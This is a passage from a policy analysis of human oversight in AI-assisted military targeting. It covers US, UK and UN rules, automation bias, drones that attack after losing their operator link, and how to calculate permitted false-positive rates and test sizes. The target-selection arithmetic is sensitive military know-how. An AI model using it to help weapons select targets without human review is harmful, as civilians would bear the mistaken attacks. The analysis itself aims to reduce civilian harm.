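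The directive also leaves unclear whether an error that an operator approved counts as an unintended engagement. Its definition covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". If software fires at the farmer's truck by itself, the attack clearly fits. If an operator mistakes the truck for a military vehicle and approves the attack, the definition can be read narrowly to exclude it, because she intended to hit that truck, or broadly to include it, because she intended to hit only military vehicles. The revised version should settle the point, because under the narrow reading approval would remove the mistake from the category of error that the directive tries to minimise.

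The directive requires that operators have an interface they can readily understand and that shows the system's status. It does not require the interface to show evidence the software has not already used, and it does not mention automation bias.

The presidential memorandum that ordered the revision barely indicates what will replace these rules. The White House requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Both a human veto and human approval could meet that definition. The memorandum mentions human oversight only to criticise other countries for neglecting it, though it keeps commanders accountable for how their forces use AI.

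A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The department had still not issued a new directive by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian summary of Washington Post reporting.

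The military's targeting doctrine, revised in April, is more explicit about the direction of change. NDTV reports that it says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also tells the military to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". That wording treats oversight as the remedy for over-reliance, but the person overseeing the AI can also rely on it too much, which is what automation bias means.

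Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

In June, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. If "near miss" included a false nomination that a reviewer refused, the military could begin to count these refusals, which are now missing from the record. The bill would also require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which could produce Elish's crumple zone if those people lacked time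 or evidence. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

New requirements would still need people to carry them out. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches staff about the department's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody would notice if a system's false positives doubled in a new region or season.

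### Britain and the UN talks

British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" of military AI, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Related guidance refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context. Neither phrase specifies whether a person must approve each target. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, reports that defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

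The official's argument is about speed and competition, and it has some force where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. But it does not justify more false positives. A looser threshold relies on a reviewer to refuse mistaken targets, so if Britain removed the reviewer, it would have to tighten the threshold to keep mistaken engagements from increasing. It might also struggle to tell whether they had increased. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

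A draft UN text would have gone further than either country's policy. Government experts meeting in Geneva under the CCW had included a provision that a person should verify AI-selected targets before an attack. RTVI reports that on 4 September, the last day of the session, American and Russian diplomats secured the removal of that provision and of requirements that the systems work predictably and reliably. Adevărul quotes Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, who warned that weak rules could mean more harm to civilians and less accountability.

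News reports on the talks do not mention any agreed text on automation bias. The United States launched a non-binding declaration on military AI in 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls for training people who use or approve such systems so that they can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Training may help, but the declaration does not require anyone to measure whether trained reviewers reject more of the software's mistakes.

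The experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In November a review conference gave them two more years to develop it and recommend its legal status, News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

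About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could keep a requirement for human verification out of the final text.

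## Setting and testing the rate for different weapons

Neither the law nor American policy supplies a permitted error rate, so a force that wants one has to choose it. The force can set a limit on mistaken engagements, measure its reviewers' false-approval rate (*h*), and then work out how often the software may nominate non-targets:

permitted false-positive rate = limit on mistaken engagements / *h*

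Suppose the limit is one mistaken engagement per 1,000 non-targets examined, a figure with no authority beyond making the arithmetic easy.

| Reviewer | *h* | Permitted false-positive rate | False nominations per 10,000 non-targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Refuses three in ten false nominations | 70% | 0.14% | 14 |
| Like Holbrook's students | 66% | 0.15% | 15 |
| Like the West Point cadets | 31% | 0.32% | 32 |
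| As in the original example | 10% | 1% | 100 |

With a reviewer who refuses three in ten false nominations, a force can accept hardly any more of them than it could with a weapon that fires alone. If the reviewer is no longer there and the threshold stays the same, every false nomination in the last column becomes a mistaken engagement. The force with the best reviewer then attacks 100 wrong objects, ten times the limit, because it had loosened its threshold the most.

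The permitted rate is only a ceiling, because a reviewer who also refuses many correct nominations justifies less loosening under the *h*/*t* rule.

The right limit also depends on how many non-targets the weapon will examine. If Patriot's software had examined all of the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties in 2003, a limit of one in 1,000 would have permitted about 41 friendly losses, compared with the two that occurred. A force should therefore set the limit by dividing the number of mistakes it could accept in a whole campaign by the number of non-targets it expects the weapon to examine, counting each vehicle or aircraft once, however often the sensor detects it.

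### Seconds to veto a missile

A crew defending a ship or base can check whether an object answers a friend-or-foe query, how fast and high it is flying, and whether a friendly aircraft should be there, but they can rarely do all of this in the seconds before the system fires. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, writes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that even a perfectly attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act. Working out that a track is false takes longer. Scharre's report for CNAS similarly says that giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel in a self-driving car moving at highway speed in dense traffic creates "merely the illusion of control".

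A force should assume that *h* is close to 100 percent here unless drills with false tracks show otherwise. Even if a crew vetoed three false targets in ten, the permitted rate would rise only from 0.1 to 0.14 percent, so human review justifies almost no loosening of the limit. Commanders who still want a low threshold should justify it by the danger the missile poses and estimate how many friendly aircraft that threshold puts at risk.

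People have more influence before the engagement, when they decide how long to leave the system in automatic mode. Suppose 1,000 friendly flights a day pass a battery at evenly spaced times, and the software misidentifies one in 1,000. If automatic mode is on all day, the battery will shoot down about one friendly aircraft a day. If the same crew, with the same *h*, uses automatic mode for only the 20 minutes a day when an attack is most likely, about 14 flights a day are at risk, and the expected loss falls to one aircraft in 72 days.

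### Drones that lose their link

A drone pilot can study the target on video until the link fails, which in Ukraine often happens just before impact. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, a report on an interview with the Ukrainian drone analyst Dmytro Zhluktenko, describes the usual remedy, target lock. The pilot identifies and marks an object, and the software keeps following it if jamming cuts the connection. The Hornet, an attack drone with a satellite link, can also lose its connection in a steep dive.

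With target lock, the pilot finishes reviewing the target before the link fails, so a good pilot can justify a somewhat looser threshold as long as the software stays on the marked object. At the loose setting in the earlier example, reviewers approve attacks on 90 targets and 10 non-targets, which already reaches the limit. If the lock jumped to a non-target in 2 percent of attacks, it would add almost two more mistakes, and the force would have to tighten the threshold.

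Other drones look for a target after losing contact. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes operators guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target itself. He warns that an error could endanger friendly forces or civilians. Semafor also reported in June that drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jammed. Zhluktenko, however, said that people still play a significant part in choosing targets in every system now in use. Practice may vary between models and units, and "targeting" can mean either following a marked truck or finding a new one.

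That difference matters a great deal at the scale of this war. According to a defence source quoted by Janes (2026), Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in about three months, and most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. If 10,000 drones of some kind each examined ten non-targets after losing their links, about 100 would attack the wrong object at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, compared with about 960 at the 1 percent rate that having a good reviewer had justified.

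Averaging lost links into *h* would lower the permitted rate, but not by enough for the places where jamming is concentrated. If one nomination in ten gets no review and the drone attacks anyway, an *h* of 10 percent becomes 19 percent, and the permitted rate falls from 1 to 0.53 percent. Where jamming cuts nearly every link, a force using that rate would still make about five times as many mistakes as the limit allows.

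It would be safer to give the drone separate rules for when it loses its link to the pilot. The simplest rule is to abandon the attack unless the pilot has already marked an object. Cummings notes that the Global Hawk surveillance drone lands itself at an emergency airfield when it loses its link, although a small attack drone may have no way to return. A less restrictive rule would switch the software to the stricter threshold meant for use without human review. Nominations still awaiting approval would have to meet that threshold too. Otherwise, the drone could attack an object it had nominated only because a person was supposed to check it.

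Some drones are designed to work without a link to their operator. RSIS (2026) points out that AI guidance makes a drone immune to jamming by removing the need for this link. That gives forces a reason to omit human review from the start, even where jamming is light.

A Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 seems to have worked this way. Operators sent a drone towards a petrol station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks chose the final aim point, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. The drone failed to clear a nearby building and exploded, killing three civilians. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none emitting radio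 traffic.

The deaths resulted from a collision, so they can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate, but the case shows a problem in measuring one. If the software had found a propane tank, its designers could have counted that as a correct recognition even if the tank was civilian property and not a legitimate target. A valid test has to label objects by whether a force may attack them, which often can't be determined from the type of object alone.

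Measured rates can also go out of date quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheeting might save a tank by hiding it from the software, but a drone that keeps searching could then attack something else.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes an earlier Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. A threshold for telling soldiers from civilians doesn't apply under such instructions, so only the choice of where and when to send the drones protects civilians.

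The best-known performance figures from Ukraine are hit rates. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. It would also make drones more likely to hit wrongly approved objects. If 15 percent of the loose setting's 100 approved attacks succeeded, the drones would hit about 13 targets and one or two non-targets. At 75 percent, they would hit about 67 targets and seven or eight non-targets. A force that had tolerated a poor reviewer because most of its drones missed would need a better reviewer once most of them hit.

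### Hours to check a target list

A looser threshold is easiest to justify for strikes planned in advance, because staff can look at last week's footage, ask for another sensor, check the date of a database entry or call the agency that wrote it. If those checks keep *h* at 10 percent on the software's real mistakes, a rate of 1 percent meets the illustrative limit.

Cummings describes how teams of analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers may spend days or weeks on a fixed target, and she thinks human control is most meaningful at final approval. But in one of her own examples, the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the reviewers failed to notice that the coordinates were about 500 yards from the intended warehouse.

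An *h* measured in one headquarters may not apply in another. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the US Joint Staff had not standardised how sure officers must be before they treat a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that its task was only to standardise the terms for levels of certainty. Two commands could therefore apply different standards to the same evidence, and each should measure *h* for its own reviewers.

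The permitted rate should also change with the schedule. If a commander brings an attack forward from next week to tonight, the reviewers lose the time that justified the looser threshold. The commander should then restore the strict threshold or strike only the targets that staff have fully checked.

### How many trials a test takes

If a weapon wrongly attacks a share *p* of non-targets, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent after roughly 3/*p* trials, so testers need about that many trials without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *p*.

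| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1% | About 300 | About 470 |
| 10% | About 30 | About 46 |

A weapon's true error rate has to be well below the limit for the weapon to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is 0.05 percent, half the limit, the weapon has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a mistake. At 0.01 percent, the chance rises to 74 percent.

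The trials must also be independent of one another and resemble the weapon's actual use. Three thousand frames of the same farm truck are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Even a test on 3,000 different vehicles may show nothing about how the software handles snow if they were all filmed in summer.

### Testing the machine and the reviewer apart

Testing the software and the reviewer separately looks far cheaper. If the software nominates none of 300 non-targets, its false-positive rate is probably below 1 percent. If reviewers refuse all of 30 false nominations, *h* is probably below 10 percent. Multiplying the two limits gives 0.1 percent after only 330 trials instead of 3,000. (Since either result could be misleading, the two together guarantee only 90 percent confidence. Raising that to 95 percent takes about 400 trials.)

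The 30 false nominations are hard to find because they must be mistakes the software actually made. Software with a false-positive rate of 1 percent must examine about 3,000 non-targets to make 30 such mistakes. Testing the whole system on 3,000 non-targets would take the reviewers no longer than separate testing, because they would see about 30 false nominations either way. Separate testing therefore saves effort mainly when the force already has a collection of the software's mistakes.

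Testing reviewers on ordinary pictures of tractors could understate how often they approve the software's own mistakes, because human and machine errors can be correlated. Reviewers who are wrong about 10 percent of those pictures could approve 40 percent of the software's mistakes. The permitted false-positive rate would then be 0.25 percent, and a force that had allowed 1 percent would make four times as many mistaken engagements as its limit allows.

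The reviewers also need realistic working conditions. At the loose setting, 30 false nominations would arrive with about 29 correct ones, and the test would take one reviewer about three hours at the 3.1 minutes per nomination in the earlier example. At the strict setting, the same 30 would be mixed with about 240 correct ones, and the test would take 30 hours at 6.7 minutes each. Showing the reviewer only the false nominations would be quicker, but the reviewer would soon learn to refuse everything.

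Planted false nominations can help keep reviewers alert. They also let a force measure *h* in service, because the force knows the right answer to each one. If reviewers approve 3 of 60, the best estimate of *h* is 5 percent, but the force can be 95 percent confident only that *h* is below about 12 percent. The cautious permitted rate is then about 0.8 percent. Planting known real targets as well would measure the true-approval rate and reveal whether a reviewer had started to refuse everything.

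With this method, staff can plant only the mistakes that somebody discovered. A false nomination that neither the reviewer nor any later investigator caught remains in the records as a success. The planted cases will therefore tend to be easier to catch than the real ones, and the measured *h* will be too low. Testing on recordings of places where investigators later established what every vehicle was would reduce this problem, but it would cost more.

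### Faults that repeat

Even when the average rate of false positives is accurate, a weapon may make the same mistake many times in a row. Scharre's report for CNAS compares weapons that could use the same sensor to find enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, so it has little opportunity to find a wrong one. The Harpy drone can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, but it can make only one mistaken engagement because it destroys itself in its attack. A reusable drone that fired without approval could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and so could every other drone with the same software.

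Scharre gives a real example of a shared fault, though it did not involve firing a weapon. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, all their onboard computers shut down. Testers had not discovered how the software would react to the crossing.

Suppose 50 armed drones carry four missiles each, and their software mistakes snow-covered tractors for rocket launchers. Without review, they could attack 200 tractors before anyone corrected the fault. People vary more, and Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake. If each reviewer independently approved 70 percent of the tractors, the chance that all of the first ten would be approved is less than 3 percent. If a refusal led staff to examine the software, they could stop the remaining attacks.

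A reviewer with a high *h* can therefore help reveal repeated faults, even though having that reviewer barely changes the permitted rates in the table. This is a reason to keep the reviewer, but not to loosen the threshold. The benefit depends on reviewers judging differently from one another, which they may not do if they all see the same misleading image, and on the force investigating refusals instead of moving on to the next nomination.

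Raising the threshold is a poor substitute for that alarm. Scharre cites research in which image-recognition software was more than 99.6 percent confident that patterns resembling static or wavy lines were animals and objects. A person would reject such a target at once, but a drone that had lost its link would attack it even at a very strict threshold. A force should therefore also limit how long a drone can search alone, how far it can go and how many times it can fire.

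### Certifying the weapon instead of requiring control

Cummings argues in Technology and Society that demanding human control in the last moments of an attack puts too much faith in people under pressure. In 1994, American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. One government investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

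She proposes certification at two levels. People would certify in advance that a target is legitimate and set the conditions under which a force may attack it. Rigorous tests would then have to show that the weapon identifies such targets, and responds to changing events, significantly better than people in similar circumstances. If a weapon met that standard, she believes forces would be obliged to use it. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection against liability for battlefield accidents.

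Under the illustrative limit, a weapon certified to work alone would need a false-positive rate of at most 0.1 percent. Jamming the link to a reviewer would not change that rate, which is a considerable advantage over relying on the reviewer. But outperforming people is not enough where people do badly. The Australian trainees shot about 42 percent of the harmless people they saw in clear footage. A weapon that shot 30 percent would outperform the trainees and still have a rate 300 times the limit.

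Cummings admits that engineers do not know how to predict when recognition software will misidentify something. In 2019, she considered such software far too unreliable for moving targets. That was before the weapons now in use in Ukraine, but their widespread use doesn't show that they would pass her test. She considers the Tomahawk missile good enough for fixed, well-mapped targets, but the strike on the Minab school illustrates that a missile can accurately hit a building that people chose by mistake. Her separate certification of targets would have to catch that error, so the quality of human review still matters.

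### Agreeing on a limit

A numerical limit also requires agreement on how much risk is acceptable and to whom. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, proposes a method taken from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The method combines the hazard from the weapon, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the measures available to reduce harm. Regulators would place the likelihood and severity of harm on a matrix, account for the quality of the evidence, and compare the result with the risk a community will accept.

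This would allow different limits for the same software. A false-positive rate that was acceptable in an empty stretch of sea might be intolerable beside a hospital, where more people are exposed and many cannot leave. Considering the evidence behind a rate is also useful, because an *h* of 10 percent from 300 realistic trials deserves more weight than the same figure from a manufacturer's estimate.

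A qualitative matrix alone cannot determine whether the limit should be one mistake in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Blanchard and colleagues would leave that decision to a forum of many interested groups, though they acknowledge that it is hard to define a global community with the authority to decide. States that use the weapons and civilians who live where they are used have very different reasons to accept a risk, so a forum without those civilians could easily allow too many mistakes.

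### What the field records contain

Once a weapon is in service, the force needs to know whether it stays within the false-positive limit. The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm included a common database of incidents and lessons, but the DoD Inspector General reported that the Army stopped funding it before delivery. The Inspector General's summary describes the database as on track for first use in October 2025, but according to an appendix, users had found it unusable in tests, so lack of money was not the only problem.

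The department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of September 2025. One objective was to reduce target misidentification, partly through "red teams", groups that look for alternative explanations and challenge a plan's assumptions. A red team could provide the separate judgment that a looser threshold depends on. The Army revived a red-team school in 2023 but later stopped funding its instructors. The Joint Staff said it was exploring replacement training with a university.

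The Intercept (2026) reports that, on the day the inspector general's findings came out, the American commander overseeing the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. A former head of harm assessment at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called the findings a "whitewash" that understated the damage to the programme.

Even a working database of civilian harm could only help count mistaken engagements. To check its rate against the limit, the force would also need sensor logs to estimate how many non-targets the software had examined, and records of refusals to estimate *h*. If investigators found 5 mistaken engagements among 10,000 non-targets, the measured rate would be 0.05 percent, half the limit. But if they had missed two-thirds of the mistakes, the true rate would be 0.15 percent, which is over the limit.

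The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure that the department had the staff and tools to comply with federal law on civilian harm. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, replied that the department already complied and did not need one. He expected a review of the related policy to finish by the end of 2026.
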